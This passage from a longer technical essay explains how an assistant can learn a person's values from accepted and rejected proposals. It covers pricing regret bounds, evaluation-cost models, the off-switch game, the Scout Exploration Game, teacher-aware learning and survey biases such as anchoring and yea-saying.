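where revenue is the price if the buyer accepts and zero otherwise. Mistakes in the two directions have very different costs. If an upgrade is worth €30, charging €29 adds €1 to the regret and charging €31 adds €30.

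With the ellipsoid method, each halfway price loses at most R and each safe price at most ε. Setting ε = Rd²/T limits the total regret to the order of Rd² ln(T/d). Going from a thousand offers to a million therefore roughly doubles the guaranteed limit, and the average loss per offer falls towards zero.

Lower regret is possible. Kleinberg and Leighton had already shown that with a single feature, the best achievable regret grows extremely slowly, like log log T. Their seller searches more cautiously than by repeated halving. When the range of possible values is already narrow, a refusal loses the seller far more revenue than a slightly low price does, so the seller sets prices near the bottom of the range.

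Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider (2020), in *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions*, extended this to many features, with regret of order d log log T + d log d. This is nearly optimal, since no method can beat d log log T. They surround the exact region with a margin, instead of using an ellipsoid, and choose the price by the volume of this padded region. The margin's width depends on how much the seller still doesn't know about the current product. They also consider a learner who loses equally by guessing too high or too low, as when a doctor adjusts a dose. Total loss then stays below a limit of order d log d, however long the learning goes on.

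All of this assumes that buyers answer without error and don't refuse an offer just to bring later prices down. To allow for noise, Cohen and colleagues first add a safety margin to each cut. After a sale at €20, the seller concludes only that the value is at least €20 minus the margin. This preserves the original bound if the noise is tiny, meaning that it shrinks slightly faster than 1/T, where T is the number of offers. For noise of ordinary size, they combine the ellipsoid with a general-purpose learning algorithm, and their bound on regret grows roughly like T^(2/3).

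Xu and Wang (2021) showed in *Logarithmic Regret in Feature-based Dynamic Pricing* that this loss is avoidable if the seller knows the exact distribution of the noise. Regret then grows like d log T, even when an opponent picks the products. Their result covers the logistic rule with a known β. But they also proved that if the noise follows a bell curve whose spread is unknown, regret must grow at least like √T, even if the seller already knows the weights and every product is the same. The unknown spread corresponds to an unknown sharpness β, so the difficulty of distinguishing how much people care from how reliably they answer also reduces revenue. For example, if the price equals the expected value, buyers accept half the time whatever the spread of the noise, so a seller could repeat that offer forever without learning the spread.

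If even the shape of the noise is unknown, the best achievable growth is about T^(2/3). *Improved Algorithms for Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (Tullii, Gaucher and colleagues, 2024) achieves this rate under the mild condition that the probability of a sale never jumps as the price changes. The seller sometimes picks prices at random to estimate the weights. Once the weights give a good enough estimate of the current product's value, the seller tests mark-ups and mark-downs from that estimate and drops those that do badly.

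The most recent of these results, by Feng and Rezaeimoghadam, allows the weights to drift. Their method has regret of order (d² + d^(3/2) √(TV)) log² T, where V is the total distance the weights move over all T rounds. No method can do better than √(TV) + log log T, so for a fixed number of features this regret is close to the best possible.

The table compares these rates for ten thousand offers. It omits constants, the number of features and, for drifting weights, the extra logarithms, so only the contrast between the rows is meaningful.

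| What the seller faces | Growth of regret | At T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, best known method | log log T | 2 |
| No noise, ellipsoid method | log T | 9 |
| Noise with a known distribution | log T | 9 |
| Bell-curve noise with unknown spread | at least √T | 100 |
| No noise, weights that drift by V = 1 | √(TV) | 100 |
| Noise of unknown shape | T^(2/3) | 464 |

Even this comparison is a little unfair. As Feng and Rezaeimoghadam note, the noiseless results compare the seller with one who charges each buyer their full value, while the noisy results compare the seller with one who knows the probabilities but not the individual buyer's value. The word "noise" can also mislead. Liu and colleagues also treat buyers whose answers flip with a fixed probability, and obtain regret on the order of d log T. Xu and Wang object that this is a different problem from theirs. If answers merely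 flip, the best price is still the product's value, but if the value itself varies from buyer to buyer, the best price may be well above or below the average value, and the seller has to find it.

One person will never answer ten thousand proposals, so it helps if a travel assistant already has a fair idea of β, perhaps from other travellers. Its problem is then much easier than if it had to learn β along the way.

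### Proposals that are hard to judge

Doubling A looked like a cheap way to get more information. It may not be, because a bigger change takes more effort to judge, and people who can't easily judge a proposal tend to refuse it. Zhu and colleagues build this into the response model with a framework that they call ProSE. In the notation used here, their rule is

P(accept) = σ(β(gain − ρ × g(distance)))

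The distance is how far the proposal is from the current state, g converts that distance into effort, and ρ measures how strongly effort deters this person. The product ρ × g(distance) is the *evaluation cost*. It works like the threshold c, except that it increases with the size of the change.

The rule comes from a theory of limited effort. A person starts with a default tendency to accept or reject, and departing from it takes mental work. The larger the proposed change, the more the default shifts towards rejection. Zhu and colleagues support this assumption with older research, which found that people's attachment to the status quo grows with the size of the change.

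Suppose that effort grows with the square of the distance, that A lies at distance 1 and double-sized A at distance 2, and that ρ = 1. Evaluating the two proposals then takes efforts of 1 and 4. A now has the same acceptance probabilities that C had when evaluation took no effort, and it still yields 0.24 bits. Double-sized A falls from 0.50 bits to 0.04, because almost everyone refuses it whatever they value. Refusing a sweeping proposal is therefore weak evidence about a person's goals, and an assistant that ignores the effort of evaluation will read far too much into it.

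The assistant usually has to learn ρ as well, and here the most useful proposals turn out to be ones that the person will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues measure usefulness by *Fisher information*, which says how sharply the probability of an answer responds to a small change in ρ. For a proposal at distance t with probability of acceptance p, it is

β² × g(t)² × p(1 − p)

The factor g(t)² grows with distance, because ρ barely affects a proposal that is trivial to judge. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when acceptance and rejection are equally likely, and it is zero when the answer is certain.

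Their proof assumes that effort grows without limit as proposals get more distant, and that it eventually outgrows the gain. The information is zero at distance zero. Very far away, the person almost certainly refuses, and p shrinks so fast that the information returns to zero, so the maximum must lie somewhere in between. It can't lie where acceptance is more likely than rejection, because further out there must be a point where the two are equally likely, and both p(1 − p) and g(t)² are larger there. It can't lie at that point either, because p(1 − p) is at its peak, so a small step outwards hardly changes it, while g(t)² still increases and raises the information. The maximum must therefore lie where rejection is more likely than acceptance.

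In their illustration, the gain equals the distance t, the effort is t², ρ is 0.5 and β is 1. The person is most likely to accept at distance 1, with a probability of 0.62, and the information about ρ is 0.24. At distance 2, acceptance and rejection are equally likely and the information is 4. The information peaks at about 12 near distance 3, where the person accepts 17% of the time. An assistant that maximised acceptance would therefore get about a fiftieth of the information it could get from each answer.

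The theorem concerns learning ρ, not which proposals best reveal what the person values. Zhu and colleagues don't recommend seeking rejections for their own sake. Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, looks two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it computes the probability of a yes and a no, updates its beliefs for each answer, and finds the best second proposal under those beliefs. It then makes the first proposal with the highest expected final value.

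They tested the planner on simulated users. In the main task, a design moves along a short shared corridor and then into one of four branches. The user wants to reach the end of one branch, but the assistant doesn't know which, and it has five proposals to get there. The end of the right branch is worth 9.5 to the user and lies six steps from the start. With ρ = 0.30, jumping there directly has an evaluation cost of 0.30 × 6² = 10.8, which is more than 9.5, so the user would probably reject the design they want. Two jumps of three steps have an evaluation cost of 2.7 each, and the user gains more than that from each jump.

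Over 200 random seeds, the planner reached the right end in 51.5% of runs. A method that learns about the individual user but looks only one proposal ahead did so in 21.5%, and a one-step method that assumes an average user's evaluation cost did so in 20.0%. A planner that knew the user's preferences and evaluation cost from the start succeeded in 99% of runs, so there was still a lot left to learn in five proposals.

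A smaller task isolates the benefit of asking in order to learn. The assistant can make two proposals, and there are two possible goals, one worth 5 to the user and the other 4. It can propose a goal straight away, or first propose a halfway point, which is worth 1 if it is on the way to the preferred goal and −3 if it is on the way to the other. PROSE-PLAN always started with a halfway point and ended at the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. The one-step method always proposed a goal straight away and reached the preferred one in 55.0%. A method that looked two steps ahead but ignored how the first answer would change the assistant's beliefs reached it in 55.5%, so nearly all the improvement came from planning to learn. The average value to the user rose only from 4.53 to 4.73, because the other goal was worth nearly as much as the preferred one.

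All the users were simulated, and they answered according to the same formula that the planner used to interpret them, which is as favourable a test as a planner can have. The advantage disappears when proposals are easy to judge. At ρ = 0.18, judging the direct jump in the corridor task takes about 6.5 in effort for a gain of 9.5, and PROSE-PLAN did no better than the stronger of the two one-step methods. The same happened when the shared corridor was valuable enough that easy, generic proposals served the user well. Distance on a graph is also a crude measure of effort. In a program, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, a small edit that many other parts depend on may be harder to check than a long, self-contained one.

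### Asking or acting

An assistant can also make a change without asking. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives a way to compare acting with asking. Let u be the change's value to the person. Acting is worth the average of u, and switching off, the assistant's third option, is worth zero. A person who knows u and never errs allows the change only if u is positive, so asking is worth the average of max(u, 0). This can't be lower than the value of either alternative, because max(u, 0) is always at least u and at least zero. It is strictly higher than both whenever the assistant thinks u could be either positive or negative.

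Suppose the traveller has accepted A and rejected B. The posterior probability is then 0.75 for w = 0.8, 0.23 for w = 0.5 and 0.02 for w = 0.2. For each change, the assistant can now compare acting with asking.

| Change | Make it unasked | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.158 | 1.167 | 1.073 |
| B | −0.158 | 0.142 | 0.017 |
| C | 0.158 | 0.301 | 0.175 |
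| D | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.881 |

The choice between asking and acting is close for C. Making the change unasked is worth 0.158 on average, including a one-in-four chance of spending €20 of the traveller's money on an hour they don't value enough. A traveller who never errs would reject the change in every such case, so asking them would be worth 0.301, nearly twice as much. With β = 2, the traveller sometimes accepts a bad change and more often rejects a good one, so asking is worth only 0.175. If β falls below about 1.6, asking is worth less than acting.

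The assistant's uncertainty matters as much as the traveller's reliability. The assistant is almost sure that A is good, so the traveller has little to correct, and asking mainly risks a mistaken refusal. Asking about D also looks unhelpful by the same calculation, but the logistic rule probably overstates how often people refuse D. A designer who uses such a table to let an assistant act without asking is relying on the estimated β. If that estimate is too low, the assistant will dismiss refusals that the traveller meant.

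### Knowing when to stop

Questions also take up the traveller's time. An answer can improve the decision at hand by at most the gap between acting on the current estimate and asking someone who never errs. For C the gap is 0.142. If the burden of interrupting the traveller is greater than that, the assistant shouldn't ask, however uncertain it is. For A the gap is 0.008, so almost any burden is too much. An answer about A would still provide 0.08 bits of information, but it would hardly ever change what the assistant does.

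Zhu and colleagues show that, under a mild smoothness condition, an answer can change the expected value of later decisions by at most an amount proportional to the square root of its information gain. An answer with no information gain therefore can't improve later decisions, and even one with a large information gain may not improve them.

A question that isn't worth asking for one decision may be worth asking if the answer will also guide later ones. Suppose an interruption subtracts 0.05 from the total value and β is 2. For a single trip, asking about C is worth 0.175 − 0.05 = 0.125, less than the 0.158 from going ahead. If the traveller will face the same choice on several trips and the assistant will follow today's answer on all of them, each trip is worth 0.175 instead of 0.158. The 0.05 is subtracted only once, so asking is better if there are at least three trips.

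The ellipsoid method follows the same logic by setting its tolerance to ε = Rd²/T. With two features, the seller stops exploring a direction once the possible values of an offer span less than R/5 if there are 20 offers to come, or less than R/250 if there are 1,000. An assistant that someone will use for a week should settle for a rough estimate sooner than one they will use for years.

Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that, in a broad class of cases, even a website that could go on recommending indefinitely does best to settle on one category after a finite number of recommendations and never leave it. Their proof relies on visitors' tastes staying the same. A traveller's tastes may change, so an assistant that has stopped asking should still try an informative proposal now and then.

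### When the person knows less than the agent

The argument for asking assumed that the person knows what the plan is worth to them, but the agent often knows something relevant that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that the best joint strategy in this case can have the agent act without asking, even when the person reasons perfectly.

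The travel assistant can be in this position when its lock-screen button is labelled only "Rebook?". Suppose the assistant knows whether the alternative is an express or a slow train, and the traveller knows whether they have a meeting. The four combinations are equally likely, and the gains are as follows.

| | Meeting | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Express | +2 | −0.2 |
| Slow train | −2 | +1 |

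If the assistant always asks, a traveller with a meeting can't tell whether a proposal is worth +2 or −2 and may as well refuse. A traveller without one accepts, since the average of −0.2 and 1 is positive, and the overall average gain is 0.2. The average gain rises to 0.7 if the assistant books the express unasked and asks only about slow trains. The traveller understands this rule, so they know that any question refers to a slow train and answer it correctly. However, a traveller without a meeting now sometimes gets an express they would have turned down.

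A button that named the train would raise the average to 0.75, and the assistant would ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never lowers what the person and the agent can achieve together. But they find that adding a limited channel can make the agent defer less often under the best joint strategy, so a designer can't assume that more communication will make the agent ask more often.

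## All the steps in one system: the Scout Exploration Game

The robot scouts in several earlier examples come from the Scout Exploration Game, in which Yuan and colleagues combined the steps described so far in one system and tested it with people.

Three scouts have to find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, from the bottom right corner to the top left. Some tiles hide devices, including bombs, and the scouts discover what a tile holds only when one of them comes close. They also pursue four goals: saving time, exploring tiles, collecting gold bricks (the "resources") and investigating suspicious circuits that may be bombs. The goals conflict, since a detour to a gold brick takes time. Each goal has a percentage weight, and the four weights sum to 100. A human commander, who can't enter the map or steer the scouts, knows these weights, but the scouts don't.

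The researchers wrote seven sets of weights and gave each player one at random. Four have a single dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and one gives weight to everything except resources.

In each round, three scouts each propose a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each one separately, so there are eight possible combinations of answers. If the commander accepts a route, the scout follows it as far as the map allows. If not, the scout makes a new plan from the updated weights and carries it out without asking again. The researchers allow only one set of proposals per round because a commander who could keep rejecting routes until the right one appeared would in effect be controlling the robots remotely. This rule also complicates the baseline, because the commander has to compare each route with a replacement that the scout hasn't planned yet.

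### Why the scouts propose their best plan

To value a plan, the scouts simulate the rest of the game and record how far the team gets with each of the four goals, averaging over several guesses about the hidden tiles. These averages are the plan's features, and the scouts pick the plan whose features have the highest weighted sum. There are far too many possible plans to check them all, so the scouts search a smaller set built with rules of thumb.

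Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose their best current plans rather than the proposals with the highest information gain. The most informative proposal is usually one that the scouts are unsure about, and a commander who sees a series of doubtful routes may conclude that the robots are unreliable. The best current plan also shows the commander what the scouts believe. If the commander cares a lot about bombs and none of the three routes goes near a suspicious circuit, the commander can see that the scouts' estimate is wrong and correct it.

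This argument is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, since all the scouts chose their proposals in the same way. As with D in the travel assistant example, the risk is that everyone gives the same answer to the best-looking plan. Three proposals a round on a changing map probably provide more variety than a weekly train journey.

### The literal step

The scouts update their estimate in two steps. In the first they use a *literal reading*, which treats each answer as a judgement of that proposal alone. They sort the candidate plans into those that include scout i's route and those that leave it out, and add up the features in each group. If aᵢ is the total for the plans with the route and bᵢ the total for the plans without it, then

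P(accept route i) = e^(β₁w·aᵢ) / (e^(β₁w·aᵢ) + e^(β₁w·bᵢ)) = σ(β₁w·xᵢ), where xᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ

This is the logistic rule with a threshold of zero, and the baseline is whatever else the team might do. Because the formula uses totals instead of averages, the comparison is fair only if the two groups contain about the same number of plans.

The scouts then take the gradient step described earlier, for all three answers at once. With yᵢ for the answer to route i (1 or 0) and pᵢ for the predicted probability of acceptance, the slope for the whole pattern of answers y is

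g(y) = β₁ × the sum over the three routes of (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

The scouts start with a weight of 0.25 for each goal. After every round they add η × g(y) to the weights, where η is the step size, and project the result back to valid values.

### The teaching step

In the second step, the scouts use a *teaching reading*, in which they assume the commander chose the answers to move their estimate towards the truth. Yuan and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation. If someone says they like warm coffee, the listener infers that they don't want it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot". In the same way, the scouts can learn from the seven patterns of answers that the commander didn't send. The method comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

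The scouts work out where each of the eight patterns would have moved their estimate in the literal step. They assume that the commander tends to choose the pattern that would bring it closest to the true weights w*:

P(y | w*) = exp(−β₂‖w + ηg(y) − w*‖²) / the sum of the same expression over all eight patterns

The double bars stand for distance, and β₂ sets how reliably the commander picks the best lesson. The scouts then move their estimate towards the w* that would make the received pattern most likely. Following the slope of log P(y | w*) adds a third term to the update:

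new w = w + ηg(y) + 2β₂η² × (g(y) − average of g over the eight patterns)

The average weights each pattern by its probability under w*. Since the scouts don't know w*, they substitute the result of the literal step.

Suppose that only bombs and time matter, and let w be the weight of bombs and 1 − w the weight of time. The scouts start at w = 0.5, with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 20 and a step size of 0.02. The first scout's route gains two units on bombs and loses one on time, the second's loses one on bombs and gains two on time, and the third's gains one on bombs and leaves time unchanged. Each route has a weighted gain of 0.5, so the scouts expect the commander to accept each with probability 0.731. The commander accepts the first and third routes and rejects the second.

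| Answers to scouts 1, 2 and 3 | Estimate after the literal step | Probability that a teacher aiming at 0.63 sends this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes, no, yes (received)** | **0.63** | **0.19** |
| Yes, no, no | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| No, no, yes | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Yes, yes, no | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| No, no, no | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| No, yes, yes | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| No, yes, no | 0.35 | 0.04 |

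The literal step moves w from 0.50 to 0.63. The average pattern, using the probabilities in the last column, would have moved it only to 0.53. The scouts multiply the difference of about 0.10 by 2β₂η, which is 0.8 here, and add the result to 0.63 to get 0.71. The teaching step therefore increases the movement by more than half.

The two steps also treat expected answers differently. In the literal step, as in any gradient step, an expected answer hardly changes the estimate. In the teaching step, the predictions pᵢ cancel out when the scouts subtract the average, so an expected answer counts as much as a surprising one. This makes sense if the commander is teaching, because a teacher who confirms what the learner already believes does so deliberately. If the commander isn't teaching, the scouts learn more from expected answers than the evidence supports.

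### What happened with 135 students

The players were psychology students at two Californian universities. Of the 167 who passed a test on the rules, 19 failed attention checks during the game. The researchers removed another 13 as outliers, which left three groups of 45. They identified the outliers by how well the scouts' and players' estimates matched, which was also what they were measuring, and the groups lost unequal numbers (4, 2 and 7).

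The groups differed only in what the commander saw with each proposal. In the first group, the map showed the route, and a sentence identified the scout proposing it. In the second, a brief explanation gave the route's main advantage, for instance that it was among the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. The third group also saw a full explanation, which described what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' weights were changing.

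The researchers measured success with *Kendall's τ*, which compares two rankings. Four goals form six pairs. For each pair, one checks whether the scouts' estimate puts the two goals in the same order as the true weights, and then calculates

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for guessing. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. Some of the assigned sets contain ties, so the last column below is approximate.

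| What the commander saw | Average rounds | Average minutes | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals alone | 15.4 | 20.8 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Brief explanations | 16.4 | 22.5 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Full explanations | 16.2 | 32.3 | 0.5 | 75% |

In every group, the scouts' final estimate was better than the equal weights they started with. But with proposals alone, more than 45 answers raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only from the 50% expected from guessing to about 60%. The explanations made a clear difference within the first quarter of the game, or about four rounds. In all three groups, the ranking then stayed about as accurate for the remaining twelve rounds. This may be because scouts who always propose their best plan stop receiving informative answers once the estimate is roughly right.

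The difference between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant, although the players who saw full explanations spent ten minutes longer on the game. They did understand the scouts better. In the second half of the game, their guesses of the scouts' current weights were the most accurate of any group. Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons why better understanding did not lead to better answers. The players may have been too busy with the map and the three scouts to use the extra detail. The detail may also have been unnecessary, because with only eight possible patterns a player can find the best one from a rough idea of what the scouts believe.

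### What the comparison tests

Explanations affected the scouts' estimates only through the commander's answers, because the update was the same in all groups. A commander who sees only a line on a map has to work out how the route would affect four goals, and will often get it wrong. In the response model, a sentence of explanation probably raises the sharpness of the answers. A travel assistant should therefore write "two hours earlier, €10 more" next to the button. There was no clear difference between the two kinds of explanation, which suggests that little more is necessary.

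The identical update also means that the experiment can't show whether the teaching step helped. That would take a fourth group whose scouts used only the literal step. Yuan and colleagues consider the results a verification of their model, but a literal update alone might have ranked the goals equally well. They have published their code and data, so the teaching step could be partly tested without new players by rerunning the update on the recorded proposals and answers with β₂ = 0 and checking whether the rankings get worse.

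The task was also easier than learning a person's own values. The commanders read their weights off a chart that stayed on the screen throughout the game. A traveller has no such chart, and may not know whether an hour is worth €10 or €20 until they have to decide whether to take a particular train. *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, an account from BIGAI, the Beijing institute where several of the researchers work, explains that the scouts existed only in simulation and learned values for a single task.

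Kendall's τ is a coarse measure too, because it ignores the size of the weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. An estimate of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 gets a perfect score of 1, although it barely shows that the first goal dominates. An estimate of 0.70, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 gets a score of 0, although hardly any decision would change if the scouts used it. A better test would compare the plans the scouts choose under the estimated weights with those they would choose under the true ones. Yuan and colleagues list the effect on task performance as future work.

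### Do people answer as teachers?

The teaching step depends on an assumption about how people give feedback, which psychologists have tested mostly with virtual dogs. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without trampling the garden. After each step they could give anything from treats to a mild shock. If people expected the dog to collect as many treats as it could, they should have avoided rewarding it overall for going round in circles. But 36 of the 39 gave feedback that added up to a net reward for walking up the path and back through the garden, so a dog that wanted only treats would never have gone into the house. People seem to have used treats to tell the dog that a step was right.

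In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days, and two of the findings matter for the scouts. First, people's ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.93. A teacher needs to be able to judge this, because the best lesson depends on what the learner already believes. Second, people gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) extended the work to learners that actually responded to the feedback, and found the same strong tendency to use rewards as signals.

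However, people who use feedback as a signal may not choose the most instructive answer. In the first of these experiments, 17 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, but another 17 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house. A learner that assumed an ideal teacher would have misinterpreted the second group's feedback.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that the same action can earn praise or blame depending on what the learner did before. Each participant watched a virtual dog walk to a goal twice, either badly, tolerably or well. On the third walk, every dog took the tolerable route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for the first step of that walk was +9.8 if the dog had walked badly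 before, −18.3 if tolerably and −10.8 if well.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore interprets feedback as an *advantage*, the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does:

advantage = value of this action − average value under current behaviour

The advantage of a good action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which fits the fading rewards. A mediocre action has a positive advantage for a bad learner and a negative one for a good learner. The researchers used COACH to train five behaviours on a real robot. However, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can perform poorly under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was meant for, and proposed a variant that provably converges for all three.

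If commanders answer in this way, their baseline shifts with the scouts' recent proposals. A commander who cares about bombs may accept a route past one suspicious circuit while the scouts are ignoring bombs, but reject a similar route later, when the scouts have been proposing to visit three suspicious circuits. The scouts partly allow for this, because they compare each route with the team's other options at that moment. But they don't allow for a commander who compares it with last round's proposals, so they would take the later rejection as a sign that bombs matter less to the commander.

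### The risk of assuming a teacher

The teaching step has worked with people under favourable conditions. In a study in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, 20 students taught learning programs to tell good tiles from bad ones on a small grid. In each round, the program drew ten arrows on the grid and the student picked the most helpful one as an instruction. Every student taught two programs, one with the teaching step and one without. The program with the teaching step ended closer to the true values and collected more reward. When random picks replaced the students' choices, this advantage disappeared and the results varied much more, because the program treated the random picks as deliberate.

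Those students were told to teach, could choose from ten messages and could see what the learner currently believed. The commanders in the scout game could only accept or reject, and most of them had a poor idea of what the scouts believed, which makes those beliefs hard to steer. In the group with proposals alone, the players' guesses about the scouts' weights didn't improve over the game.

In the two-goal example, the estimate can become distorted if the scouts wrongly assume that the commander is teaching. Suppose the commander's true w is 0.8, the scouts' estimate has reached 0.8, and the commander judges each route by the logistic rule without trying to teach. The literal steps cancel out on average, but the teaching step still adds about 0.05 per round, because most of the answers favour bombs and the scouts treat each one as a deliberate hint. If they kept making the same three proposals,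 the estimate would drift towards 1, which would mean that the commander cared only about bombs. A commander who was teaching and could see the estimate would correct the overshoot with the next answers. One remedy is to reduce β₂ as learning proceeds. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* suggests something similar for its image-recognition tests, where a large value can make the final stage unstable.

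Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the two possible mistakes: reading a teacher literally, and reading a literal person as a teacher. They proved a ranking for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff:

teacher with teaching robot ≥ teacher with literal robot ≥ literal person with literal robot ≥ literal person with teaching robot

The proof combines three inequalities. The first holds because a teaching robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher. The second holds because a teacher's answers are at least as useful to a literal robot as a literal person's answers are. The third holds because a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. Together, they show that reading a teacher literally never does worse than reading a literal person as a teacher. The proof requires the robot to respond perfectly to the kind of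 person it assumes it is working with, which the scouts' small gradient steps only approximate.

With real people, the literal robot did even better than the theorem requires. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who walked across coloured grids on which each of three colours either was safe or lost the player points. Some played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would study their path and that its score would add to their bonus. In both groups, the literal robot identified the unsafe colours at least as accurately as the teaching robot. The difference was small and not significant among the people who were trying to teach, but the teaching robot should have been clearly ahead in that group.

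Part of the reason is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The teaching model fitted only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the teaching robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The teaching robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

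A more accurate model of the teacher does not necessarily help either. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two kinds of people. One model predicts everyone's behaviour exactly, but the robot tells the two kinds apart better with a second model that gets one kind wrong. This is because the robot assumes that both kinds are equally common when one is twice as common, and the second model's error happens to offset that mistake.

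These results come from demonstrations, which let a teacher express far more than a yes or a no does. A traveller who accepts or rejects one train at a time can do little more than judge each train, so the case for reading those answers literally is probably stronger. Milli and Dragan suggest putting the effort into robots that are easier for people to teach. The scouts' one-sentence explanations are an example, since they improved the estimate without any assumption about why the commander said yes.

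## Answers that do not reflect what the person values

The commanders in the scout game had no reason to mislead the scouts, yet their answers depended on more than the value of each route. Outside the laboratory, people let the first price influence them, agree out of politeness, approve requests without reading them, refuse proposals that take too long to judge, refuse good offers in the hope of better ones, and sometimes discover what they want only when a proposal mentions it. Each of these distorts the estimated weights differently, and a designer who knows which one is affecting the answers can partly correct for it.

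### Answers that follow the first price

If an interviewer asks whether someone would pay $100 for something they have never bought, the figure may affect what they go on to say it is worth. Economists call this *anchoring*. Hanemann, in *Some Issues in Continuous- and Discrete-Response Contingent Valuation Studies*, gives two explanations. The person may treat the starting price as a hint about what is reasonable, or may be bored and settle for a nearby figure to end the questions. Both lead to the same formula. Let v be the person's real value, s the starting price and r the value they report. If they choose r to minimise a(r − s)² + b(v − r)², where a is the pull of the starting price and b the wish to be truthful, then

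r = (1 − δ)v + δs, where δ = a / (a + b)

Hanemann describes a test of this anchoring by Boyle, Bishop and Welsh, who studied permits for a one-day deer hunt in Wisconsin. Interviewers raised or lowered the price after each answer, and the starting price varied widely from person to person. One group answered a hypothetical question, and the other could buy the permit. People with higher starting prices ended with significantly higher bids in the hypothetical group, but starting prices and final bids were not significantly correlated in the group that could buy. Hanemann reports no sample sizes, so a real purchase may have weakened the anchoring without removing it.

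An earlier Wisconsin study also found that real money changes the answers. Bishop and Heberlein offered one group of hunters cash for their permits, and 105 of 237 sold. They made only hypothetical offers to another group. The estimated average selling price was $63 for the real offers and $101 for the hypothetical ones. According to Hanemann and Kanninen, a later analysis of the study found that the hunters with hypothetical offers were noticeably unsure of their values, while those with real offers were not.

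When the payment is hypothetical, anchoring can be strong. *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies* (Bateman, Langford and colleagues, 1995) reports 2,897 interviews about paying extra tax to protect the Norfolk Broads, an English wetland, from flooding. In the main group of 2,070, interviewers asked everyone who would pay something whether they would pay a particular amount between £1 and £500. They then doubled or halved the amount twice, depending on the answers, and finally asked for the most the person would pay. Doubling the starting amount raised this final figure by about 30%, and the starting amount predicted it far better than income did. Most of the visitors had been to the Broads before, so knowing the place did not prevent anchoring. Experience may reduce it in other cases, though. Hanemann and Kanninen mention a water quality survey in which visitors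 showed clear anchoring and local residents showed none.

Suppose the traveller values an hour at €10, so w = 0.5, and the assistant's first offer prices an hour at €40. If that offer influenced the traveller as strongly as first offers did in Norfolk, the traveller would answer as if an hour were worth about €17, and the assistant would estimate w at 0.63. The effect is probably smaller here because the assistant makes real bookings.

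To detect anchoring, the designer can vary the first price at random across travellers and see whether the estimated values follow it. If they do, the designer can estimate δ and solve the formula for v. But dividing by 1 − δ magnifies the noise. At the Norfolk value of δ, about 0.37, the assistant would need roughly 2.5 times as many answers for the same precision, even if the designer knew δ exactly.

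### Saying yes by default

Some people say yes because refusing feels rude, or because they assume the interviewer's figure must be about right. Survey researchers call this *yea-saying*. In the Norfolk survey, the main group's answers to the first yes-or-no question implied an average of £140, but when the same people finally named a figure, the average was £75. A separate group of 862 people, who simply named the most they would pay, averaged £67.

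The £140 estimate depends partly on how the fitted curve continues beyond £500, and cutting the curve off there lowers the estimate to £111. At £500 the curve still gives about a 22% probability of a yes, whereas at most 5% of those who named their own figure chose £500 or more. People may have said yes out of politeness, but those who name their own figure may also understate it because they hope that others will pay. Bateman and colleagues conclude that their data fit both explanations.

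Many respondents in such surveys accept high prices. In the 120 data sets that Whitehead and colleagues collected, an average of 23% of respondents said yes at or near the highest cost. Some of them may have valued the programme that much, but researchers can't tell from the answers alone which ones did and which would have said yes to any figure.

Hanemann and Kanninen describe a response model that allows for this. If a share θ of people say yes whatever the question, and the rest answer according to their values, then

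P(yes) = θ + (1 − θ) × P(yes, if the person considers the question)

The idea comes from studies of how doses of a substance affect survival, in which some subjects would have died anyway. To estimate θ, researchers need to include prices that almost nobody would accept after thinking about them.

A follow-up question can also provoke reactions to the bargaining itself. Someone who accepts one price and then hears a higher one may resent the haggling and say no. Someone who refuses and then hears a lower price may feel pressured and refuse again, or feel guilty and give in. In Norfolk, people resisted paying double an amount they had just accepted, whether it was £10 or £500. A travel assistant that follows a refused €10 supplement with an offer of €5 may therefore learn more about how the traveller reacts to bargaining than about how much they value an hour.

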